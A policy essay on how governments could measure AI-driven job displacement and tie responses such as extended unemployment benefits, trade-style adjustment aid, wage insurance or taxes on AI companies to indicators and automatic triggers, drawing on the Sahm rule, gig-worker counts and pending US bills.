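People write their occupation on their federal tax returns, and Census Bureau and tax researchers have turned these entries into a large occupational database. Matching it to wage records would show which jobs disappeared, without waiting for every state to follow Washington State and require occupation codes from employers. But taxpayers write their occupation only once a year, so a clerk who loses her job in June and then becomes a bus driver may write "bus driver" the following spring.

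The National Directory of New Hires, a federal file, could make results available sooner. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month. Goldschlag estimates that the published wage data lag by about three quarters, so the directory could reveal a hiring slowdown half a year earlier.

AI companies could also give the statistical agencies lists of their business customers, which agency staff would confidentially match to the agencies' records. The Census Bureau already does something similar with companies named on patents. This would replace a manager's yes-or-no answer with evidence of what the firm bought, though it would miss employees who use a free chatbot.

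### The Labor Department's hub

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to study how AI affects workers. Two bills in Congress would also assign this work to the department. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) proposed that the Hub collect data from AI developers and employment data from payroll and hiring companies, and support new questions in federal surveys. A small committee of independent economists would analyze the combined data and report regularly to the department, Congress and the public. The committee may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because it would be responsible for explaining why the sources disagree.

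Plans for the Hub, which the department now calls the AI Workforce Hub, have varied. GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* reported that in March 2026 the deputy labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, described it as a central source for material such as the department's AI literacy guide and information on the legal consequences of using AI in hiring. A month later, FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) described a portal of government and private data that would open in "the coming months." By late August the department was turning to technology companies for data to supplement its surveys, partly because response rates were falling, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The Federal Reserve had started its own task force on new data sources that summer.

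The department's page, *AI Workforce Hub*, names 41 founding partners but describes the Hub in the future tense, saying it "will be an R&D lab" that brings public and private data together. On December 2, 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action Within an Ideal 12- to 24-Month* (2026) reported that a task force convened by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker Nvidia had recommended a data partnership under the Labor Department, run by BLS. This suggests that the Hub was not yet doing the job. Putting BLS in charge would be an improvement because the agency has confidentiality rules and a release calendar, but it has lost a fifth of its staff since 2024.

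California launched an official tracker of AI job losses in June (Moon, 2026, *California launches tracker for AI-related job losses*). In July, one Republican and one Democratic senator were pressing for better federal data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

### One index or several numbers

The Brookings proposal would combine AI companies' token counts with surveys of firms and workers in a single Generative AI Intensity Index. It compares the index to GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's estimate of economic growth, which changes as new data arrives.

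Anyone can check a GDPNow estimate against the growth figure the government publishes a few weeks later. No agency publishes a later, better count of jobs lost to AI, so if an index gave too much weight to one source, there would be no later figure to expose the mistake.

Goldschlag doubts that AI companies know enough about their customers to break the index down by industry, as the proposal would. Industry codes describe single workplaces, but a supermarket chain may buy one subscription for its shops, warehouses and pharmacies. Agency staff would have to match customers to the codes.

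Brookings suggests that the index would help distinguish technological change from weak demand, because technology is the likely reason when an industry's output per hour and AI use rise together. That is plausible when demand is strong. But a company that loses orders in a slump might lay off a third of its office staff and give the rest a chatbot. Its output per hour and AI use would both rise, even though the lost orders caused the layoffs.

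An index of AI use could still be a useful early sign of where to look. Combining measures of job loss into one number is riskier, because different situations can produce the same number.

### Six indicators in three invented cases

Suppose a publisher tracks six indicators for a year.

- **Stated layoff reasons:** job cuts that employers publicly blame on AI.
- **Firm survey:** the share of firms that say in confidence that AI has reduced their staff.
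- **Worker survey:** people who lost a job and say that software now does most of the work.
- **Wage records by occupation:** employment in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other occupations.
- **Hiring of young workers:** hires of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, relative to others.
- **Freelance spending:** all business payments to freelancers.

In one case, employers stop filling exposed jobs because AI does the work, but lay nobody off. In another, an ordinary recession causes layoffs that executives blame on AI. In a third, employers replace staff with AI and don't disclose the reason.

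The table shows how far each indicator moves in the direction of more displacement. A score of 1 equals an ordinary yearly change. For example, if the number of job cuts blamed on AI usually changes by 10,000 a year, a rise of 50,000 scores 5.

| Indicator | Hiring quietly stops | Recession blamed on AI | AI layoffs concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated layoff reasons | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Firm survey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
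| Worker survey | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wage records by occupation | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Hiring of young workers | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Freelance spending | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A composite index that averaged the six measures would read 1.5 for a generation shut out of office work, for a recession unrelated to AI, and for a wave of hidden layoffs. A publisher could change the weights, but the result would then depend on the weights chosen. Dropping the stated layoff reasons, for example, lowers the recession's average to 0.8 and raises the other two to 1.8. The scores also require a history of ordinary years, which most AI series are too new to have.

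Stated layoff reasons are the most misleading indicator here, because they move only in the case where AI is not the cause. The firm survey barely moves in any of the three cases. Managers who leave posts empty see no change worth reporting, and those hiding layoffs may hide them from the Census Bureau too. Total freelance spending falls equally in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Splitting it by type of work would help, because a recession cuts payments to event photographers as well as copywriters, while chatbots mostly threaten copywriters.

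Wage records by occupation distinguish a recession from the other explanations, because exposed jobs and other jobs shrink together in a recession. The worker survey then distinguishes concealed layoffs from a hiring freeze, since nobody loses an existing job in a freeze. Wage records can confirm which of the two happened if the publisher shows hires and departures separately. In a freeze, hires fall and departures stay normal, while concealed layoffs cause a jump in departures.

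A recession might hit office work harder than other work, and the wage records would then wrongly point to AI. Higher interest rates or remote work could also produce the pattern of a hiring freeze. In either case, the next step is to use linked data to compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't. If both kinds of firm cut back equally, AI is a less likely cause.

The indicators are also published at different speeds. Challenger reports employers' stated reasons for layoffs every month, while wage records take two or three quarters. In the first months of a recession blamed on AI, the stated reasons would be the most misleading of the six indicators and among the first to appear, and the wage records that contradict them would come after the headlines. Payroll companies' data on young workers take only weeks and would show no gap between AI-exposed and other jobs. A publisher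 should release the payroll data alongside the stated reasons, explain in a sentence why they differ, and say when the wage records are due.

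## Tie the number to a decision

Even if a publisher explains every disagreement between its indicators, governments may not act on them. Officials cited counts of gig workers in two of the most contested labor rules of recent years, one American and one European, but the counts had little effect on what the rules required.

### What the gig counts decided

In January 2024 the US Department of Labor issued a rule on who counts as an employee under the federal minimum-wage law. To estimate the rule's cost, the department needed a count of independent contractors, and it settled on 22.1 million. It started from the BLS count of 10.6 million people who were contracting in their main job in 2017, then raised the figure because the CWS covers a single week and leaves out side work. Business groups objected that this was far too low and cited surveys like Upwork's, which put the number of freelancers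 at around 60 million.

The department kept its estimate, but the dispute hardly mattered. The department used the count mainly to estimate the total cost of the time it assumed each contractor would spend reading the rule. A count of 60 million would have nearly tripled that cost without changing the legal test, which came from court decisions about whether a worker depends economically on the employer.

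The 2017 survey was also the newest official count in January 2021, when an earlier rule made it easier to treat workers as contractors. In February 2026 the Labor Department proposed to replace the 2024 test with something close to the 2021 version. By then BLS had published its 2023 survey, in which contractors were 7.4 percent of employed people, up from 6.9 percent in 2017. That half-point rise doesn't support either test, and the department's position changed when the party in the White House changed.

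The European number had more influence. When the European Commission proposed a law on platform work in December 2021, it announced that 28 million people in the EU worked through digital platforms. The consultancy PPMI had produced the figure for the Commission by surveying people online in nine countries and scaling up the results to all 27 member states. The main objection is that people who answer online surveys are more likely than others to work online. In 2022 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, tested its own questions in 17 European countries and found that 3.0 percent of people aged 15 to 64 had done any platform work in the past year. Across the whole EU that would be about 8.5 million people, less than a third of the Commission's figure, although household surveys like Eurostat's tend to miss side work.

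The Commission had also estimated that the law would turn between 1.7 and 4.1 million people into employees. That figure is more relevant for judging the law, but the announcements led with the 28 million. The larger number probably helped to justify an EU-wide law on a matter that national governments could have handled themselves, but it did not protect the law's main provision. The draft presumed that a platform was an employer if it met two of five criteria, and several governments, including France's, resisted. Nobody had revised the 28 million by October 2024, when the EU adopted a version that lets each country write its own presumption.

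In both places, officials chose a direction before they cited a count. With a trigger, the direction depends on the count, because legislators agree on how to respond to it before anyone knows what it will be.

### Extended unemployment benefits

American states usually pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970 a joint federal and state program, Extended Benefits, has added weeks when a state's unemployment is high and rising. The program measures unemployment in two ways. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of the jobs that unemployment insurance covers. The total unemployment rate is the familiar one, which includes everyone who is out of work and looking for a job.

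| Trigger | Level | Required rise | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, all states | 5% or more over 13 weeks | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate, if the state opts in | 6% or more over 13 weeks | None | Up to 13 |
| Total rate, if the state opts in | 6.5% or more over three months | At least 110% of the same months in either of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
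| Total rate, same option | 8% or more over three months | The same | Up to 20 |

Under the formula, nobody has to prove why people lost their jobs, and neither a governor nor Congress has to make a decision. But the formula has three known faults.

The insured rate misses unemployed people who don't claim benefits. If a third of the unemployed collect, an insured rate of 5 percent means a total rate of roughly 15 percent. The share collecting rises in recessions, when more of the unemployed have just been laid off, but even if half collect, the total rate has to reach about 10 percent before the insured rate hits 5. This matters for AI because graduates who have never held a job generally can't claim, and neither can most freelancers. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not been rising along with the unemployment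 rate.

The required rise also ends extra benefits during a long slump. Suppose a state's unemployment rate is 10 percent for three years. In the third year, the rate is 100 percent of what it was in either earlier year, short of the required 110 percent, so the extra weeks end even though jobs are just as scarce. In December 2010, Congress let states look back three years instead of two for this reason.

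Finally, states can choose whether to adopt the best trigger, which is based on the total unemployment rate. States normally pay half the cost of extended benefits, and most had not adopted this trigger when the 2008 recession began. Many did so only after Congress temporarily took over the full cost in 2009.

Congress has also passed separate laws adding emergency weeks in deep recessions. Senator Bennet's office (2024) proposed making such extensions automatic and permanent. Anthropic (2026), in an economic policy framework, also suggests an automatic trigger that works the same way in every state. But a trigger can also respond too early. If it responds at the very start of a recession, the program pays for extra weeks while many of the unemployed can still find work within the usual 26.

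### The Sahm rule and its 2024 signal

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed that the government send money to households automatically whenever a recession starts. That required a quick and simple test for a recession. Sahm's rule takes the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest such average from the previous 12 months. A result of 0.5 percentage points or more signals a recession. The rule would have signaled early in every American recession since the 1970s.

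Unemployment was 4.0 percent in May 2024, 4.1 in June and 4.3 in July, for a three-month average of 4.13. That was 0.53 points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6, just enough for a signal, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen largely because more people, many of them recent immigrants, were looking for work, and employers were laying off few people. Sahm warned at the time that the signal might be misleading for that reason. Under the original proposal, the first payments would have come to about 0.7 percent of national output, or some $200 billion in 2024.

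The rule had a nearly clean record, but there have been fewer than ten recessions since 1970, and none began after a surge of new workers like the one in 2024. An AI indicator will have no record when legislators first consider tying funding to it.

The Sahm rule would also be slow to respond to AI. The American labor force is about 170 million people, so a half-point rise in the unemployment rate is 850,000 people. Even if everyone in Challenger's tally of AI job cuts for 2026 had stayed unemployed, the rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a point.

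### When workers had to prove the cause

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which ran from 1962 until it lapsed in 2022, took the opposite approach, helping a group of workers only if the government agreed that trade had cost them their jobs. The help was generous. OnLabor, a labor law blog, lists a longer period of income support, job search and relocation money, and tax credits for health insurance.

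Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes how the need for proof undermined the program. The agency in charge rejected all 26 applications it received in roughly the first six years. After Congress loosened the standard, approval rates reached 81 percent in 1980. They fell below 15 percent in the next two years, mainly because the Reagan administration judged claims more strictly, not because trade did less harm. Congress had set a 60-day limit for decisions, but many workers still waited months or years after their layoff for any help.

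Most workers who lost their jobs to trade never got into Trade Adjustment Assistance. Equitable Growth cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

The help seems to have worked for those who got it. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Workers who retrained through the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up about $10,000 in income during the training. An earlier evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found a net loss of nearly $54,000 per participant, but it covered only four years, which included the 2008 recession. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because groups got their investigators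 by chance.

So the screening failed more than the training did. An AI program with the same design would probably do worse, because customs records can show that imports rose, but no equivalent record shows that software caused a layoff.

### Total job loss or AI job loss

A trigger can respond to all job loss or only to job loss from AI. The first kind doesn't require identifying the cause, but a pandemic or a rise in interest rates can set it off. The second requires an estimate of how much job loss AI caused, which economists still dispute.

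The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues shows how much a trigger of the second kind would depend on method. Its estimate of how far young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind drops from 17.9 to 9.1 points after an adjustment for education. If a law released money when the gap passed 10 points, the payment would depend on whether officials made that adjustment. A trigger based on Challenger's tally would be simpler but worse, because one large company's announcement could push the monthly total past almost any threshold.

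Both kinds of trigger appear in current proposals. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes expanding cash, training and wage insurance when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds." Somebody would have to estimate that disruption, probably with usage data that OpenAI and its competitors control. OpenAI also proposes aid for "industry-specific displacement." Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that this aid would bring back the restrictive eligibility rules of trade aid.

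Anthropic prefers the total unemployment rate as the main trigger, because people understand it and BLS measures it regularly. Its framework has three tiers: about 5 percent unemployment, about 10 percent, and anything above historical peaks. It also recommends watching wages, underemployment and labor's share of national income, since people can keep their jobs while the jobs get worse. Anthropic also has an interest in where the tiers are set. Its framework mentions levies on AI use only as a possibility for the third tier, so the company can expect not to face them for a long time. Unemployment has reached even the second tier's 10 percent only twice since the early 1980s. The young workers in the payroll study could fare much worse without bringing the national rate near 10 percent.

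Three House Democrats introduced a bill in the summer of 2026 that would tax AI companies and raise the rate automatically as unemployment rises. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), while unemployment is 5 percent or lower, companies would pay the greater of 2 percent of the value of the tokens their models process or 3 percent of their AI revenue. The revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. If the bill had been law in April 2020, when unemployment reached 14.8 percent, the tax on AI companies would have jumped even though the COVID-19 pandemic caused the job losses.

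Whether a trigger needs to identify the cause of job losses depends on the policy it starts. People who lose their jobs need income whether the reason was a chatbot or a canceled contract, so the government can safely tie benefits to total unemployment. But a tax or restriction on AI companies is justified by the claim that AI caused the losses, so if a pandemic sets off the trigger, the government penalizes the wrong industry.

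Several writers on the safety net draw the first half of this conclusion. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, argues that governments can act without knowing how large AI displacement will be or how fast it will come. Equitable Growth adds that if AI mainly displaces well-paid workers, a special program would unfairly give a programmer more help than a cashier who lost a job for some other reason.

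The best argument for considering why a job was lost is that some losses are harder to recover from. In an ordinary recession, an insurer lays off claims clerks and hires clerks again two years later. If software has taken over the work, the clerks need a new occupation, and extra weeks of benefits will not give them one. But an agency could identify these workers without deciding why they lost their jobs. It could offer longer training to anyone who loses a job in an occupation where employment has fallen by, say, 10 percent over two years. States that collect occupations in their wage records could do this already. The rule would also help workers whose occupation is shrinking because of imports or changing tastes, who need a new occupation just as much.

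Politicians may still want a number specific to AI. Equitable Growth cites a study of the 2004 presidential election by Yotam Margalit, who found that voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was stronger where the government had turned down more of the workers who applied for trade aid. Voters may well react to AI in the same way, which would give a government a reason to promise help specifically to workers displaced by AI. But that promise could lose it votes if the program rejects most of them.

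### How often a trigger is wrong

Suppose an indicator gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the months when nothing is wrong, and the errors in different months are unrelated. The chance of getting through 12 such months without a false alarm is 0.95^12, or about 0.54, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong is about 46 percent.

One remedy is to wait for two or three alarms in a row. The table shows how this affects false alarms and delay. The last column assumes that the indicator detects a real problem in 80 percent of months.

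| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a quiet year, unrelated errors | The same, if errors persist | Average wait when the problem is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 46% | 20% | 1.3 months |
| Two months in a row | 2.6% | 14% | 2.8 months |
| Three months in a row | 0.1% | 9% | 4.8 months |

If errors are unrelated from month to month, waiting for a second alarm in a row removes nearly all the false alarms and adds about six weeks of delay. Waiting for a third is harder to justify, since it adds two months of delay to avoid an error that was already rare. The delays are much longer with a weaker indicator. One that detects a real problem in only half of months takes an average of two months to produce a single alarm, six to produce two in a row and 14 to produce three.

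But errors in measuring AI displacement are probably related from one month to the next. If higher interest rates depress office hiring this month, they will depress it next month too. The third column assumes that the indicator is still wrong in 5 percent of quiet months overall, but that a wrong month has a 70 percent chance of being followed by another. Fewer quiet years then have any false alarm, because the errors come in clusters. But waiting for a second bad month no longer helps much, since two bad months in a row still occur in 14 percent of quiet years, five times as often as with unrelated errors. The 2024 signal from the Sahm rule was an error of this kind. The rule's result stayed at or above 0.5 for three months, so requiring three months in a row would not have prevented the mistake.

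False alarms also have to be compared with real ones. Suppose AI causes a serious wave of job losses in one year out of ten. With the one-month rule and unrelated errors, about four of the nine quiet years will have a false alarm, so four out of five years with an alarm will be false. The two-month rule reduces the false share to about one in five. If the errors persist, more than half of the alarm years will be false even under the two-month rule.

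A better remedy for persistent errors is a second indicator with different faults, such as a comparison of firms that use AI with similar firms that don't. That comparison can't be made until wage records are available, so an agency could start an inexpensive response to a faster signal, such as a drop in hiring of young workers, and then use the comparison to decide whether to continue.

### What Congress has proposed

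Congress attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget telling BLS to track AI's effects on the economy, "including job loss, creation, and displacement," as quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation. The directive does not commit anyone to respond to what BLS finds. Nine senators followed up in a letter to the agencies. As of March 2026, Congress had not passed any significant law on AI and jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Push for Better Data as AI's Workforce Impact Comes into Focus* (2026), although a February poll had found that 63 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A House draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards for states that add occupations and hours to their wage records.

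Two bipartisan bills would go further on data. One is the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025 with two Democrats and another Republican. It would add AI questions to five federal surveys within a year and write the Labor Department's research hub on AI and work into law.

The bill would change federal WARN notices too. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to describe the technology and estimate the percentage of the job losses it caused. The company described earlier, which dismissed 120 customer-service agents but would have dismissed 90 of them anyway, would report 25 percent. Readers could then work out how many jobs AI eliminated, which a checkbox wouldn't show. But the company would first decide whether a quarter of the losses is "substantial," and a good-faith estimate would satisfy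 the law even if it were badly wrong. The Labor Department would have to issue guidance on both judgments.

The most original part of the bill would have the department publish annual forecasts of employment in at least 15 occupations, two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would be a range, normally from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the actual result should fall inside it about 60 percent of the time. The department would later grade each forecast against the outcome and against simpler methods, such as extending the past trend. No existing indicator of AI displacement has such a test built in. After a few rounds, legislators would know whether the forecasts were good enough to act on.

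The bill contains no trigger. It would provide $1 million to study a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program." The study would cover how to decide who qualifies, what evidence to require and whether to grant preliminary approval before a full decision. The researchers would have to draw on the history of trade aid, so they could also recommend not requiring proof of cause. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on the bill on July 29, 2026, experts thought the biggest change might be in the tasks people do rather than mass unemployment, Roll Call reported.

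The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) is narrower. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced it on April 30, and it went to the Senate's labor committee. AI companies and their business customers could choose to send the Labor Department totals of AI use by type of task, place and age group. The department would publish a database and report to Congress each year. The government could not penalize companies for staying out or hold their absence against them. The data would improve estimates of AI use but could not show job losses, because they would not include hiring or layoffs. The bill's most useful provision for measuring displacement may be a working group on publishing employment data by age and occupation together, the breakdown in which the payroll study found its gap.

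Both bills were still proposals when Equitable Growth described them in late August. Neither would require the government to act when the numbers rise, and neither would the Clarity Act, which would make companies report AI layoffs.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The evidence on AI displacement is weak in some places and stronger in others, so legislators need responses of different sizes. A response that is cheap and easy to stop requires less proof. Suppose a three-month program costs $100 million and would save workers $500 million if the displacement is real. It is worth starting if the chance of that is above one in five. For a permanent measure that costs $4 billion a year and would save $5 billion, the chance has to be above four in five. These amounts are invented, but dividing cost by benefit gives the threshold for real programs too.

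| Evidence | Response it can support | How the response ends |
|---|---|---|
| One source moves, such as Challenger's tally | A special survey, or investigations of a sample of layoffs | After the results |
| Several sources show a problem in one group, but the cause is in dispute | Temporary apprenticeships or hiring subsidies for that group | On a date in the law |
| Total unemployment passes a preset level | Longer benefits for everyone out of work | When unemployment falls below a second preset level |
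| Employment in an occupation falls for two years | Longer training or wage insurance for people who lose jobs in it | When employment in the occupation recovers, with people already enrolled allowed to finish |
| Linked records show for several years that firms using AI cut more jobs than similar firms | Taxes or limits aimed at AI itself | By a new law |

Young people entering exposed occupations fit the second row. In Senate testimony, Palagashvili called them the clearest evidence of potential concern, but warned against treating task automation as job loss. A subsidy for hiring beginners would help them whether their difficulties come from AI, interest rates or remote work. If more employers apply than the budget allows, the agency can choose among them at random and later compare those chosen with those turned away, which would also produce evidence about what works.

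Wage insurance, in the fourth row, tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take one that pays less. The trade program offered it to workers over 50, and Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and just below that age. Those who qualified earned $18,000 more over four years, and the insurance paid for itself because they paid more in taxes and drew less in benefits. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, which is a reason to begin with a few occupations.

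The rules for ending benefits need as much care as the rules for starting them. Extended Benefits ends too early in a long slump because its formula requires a rise in unemployment, which is a sensible condition for starting the program but not for continuing it. Starting extra benefits when unemployment has risen by half a point, and ending them only when most of that rise has reversed, would avoid this. Temporary measures can also outlast their purpose because recipients will argue for keeping them, so the law should specify what evidence would justify an extension.

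Using a number as a trigger also creates the pressure to distort it that Goodhart described. An employer can easily inflate a count of AI layoffs by changing what it reports, but no company can move the national unemployment rate that way. This is another reason to tie large automatic payments to total unemployment and to use the AI estimates for decisions that people make openly and can revise.
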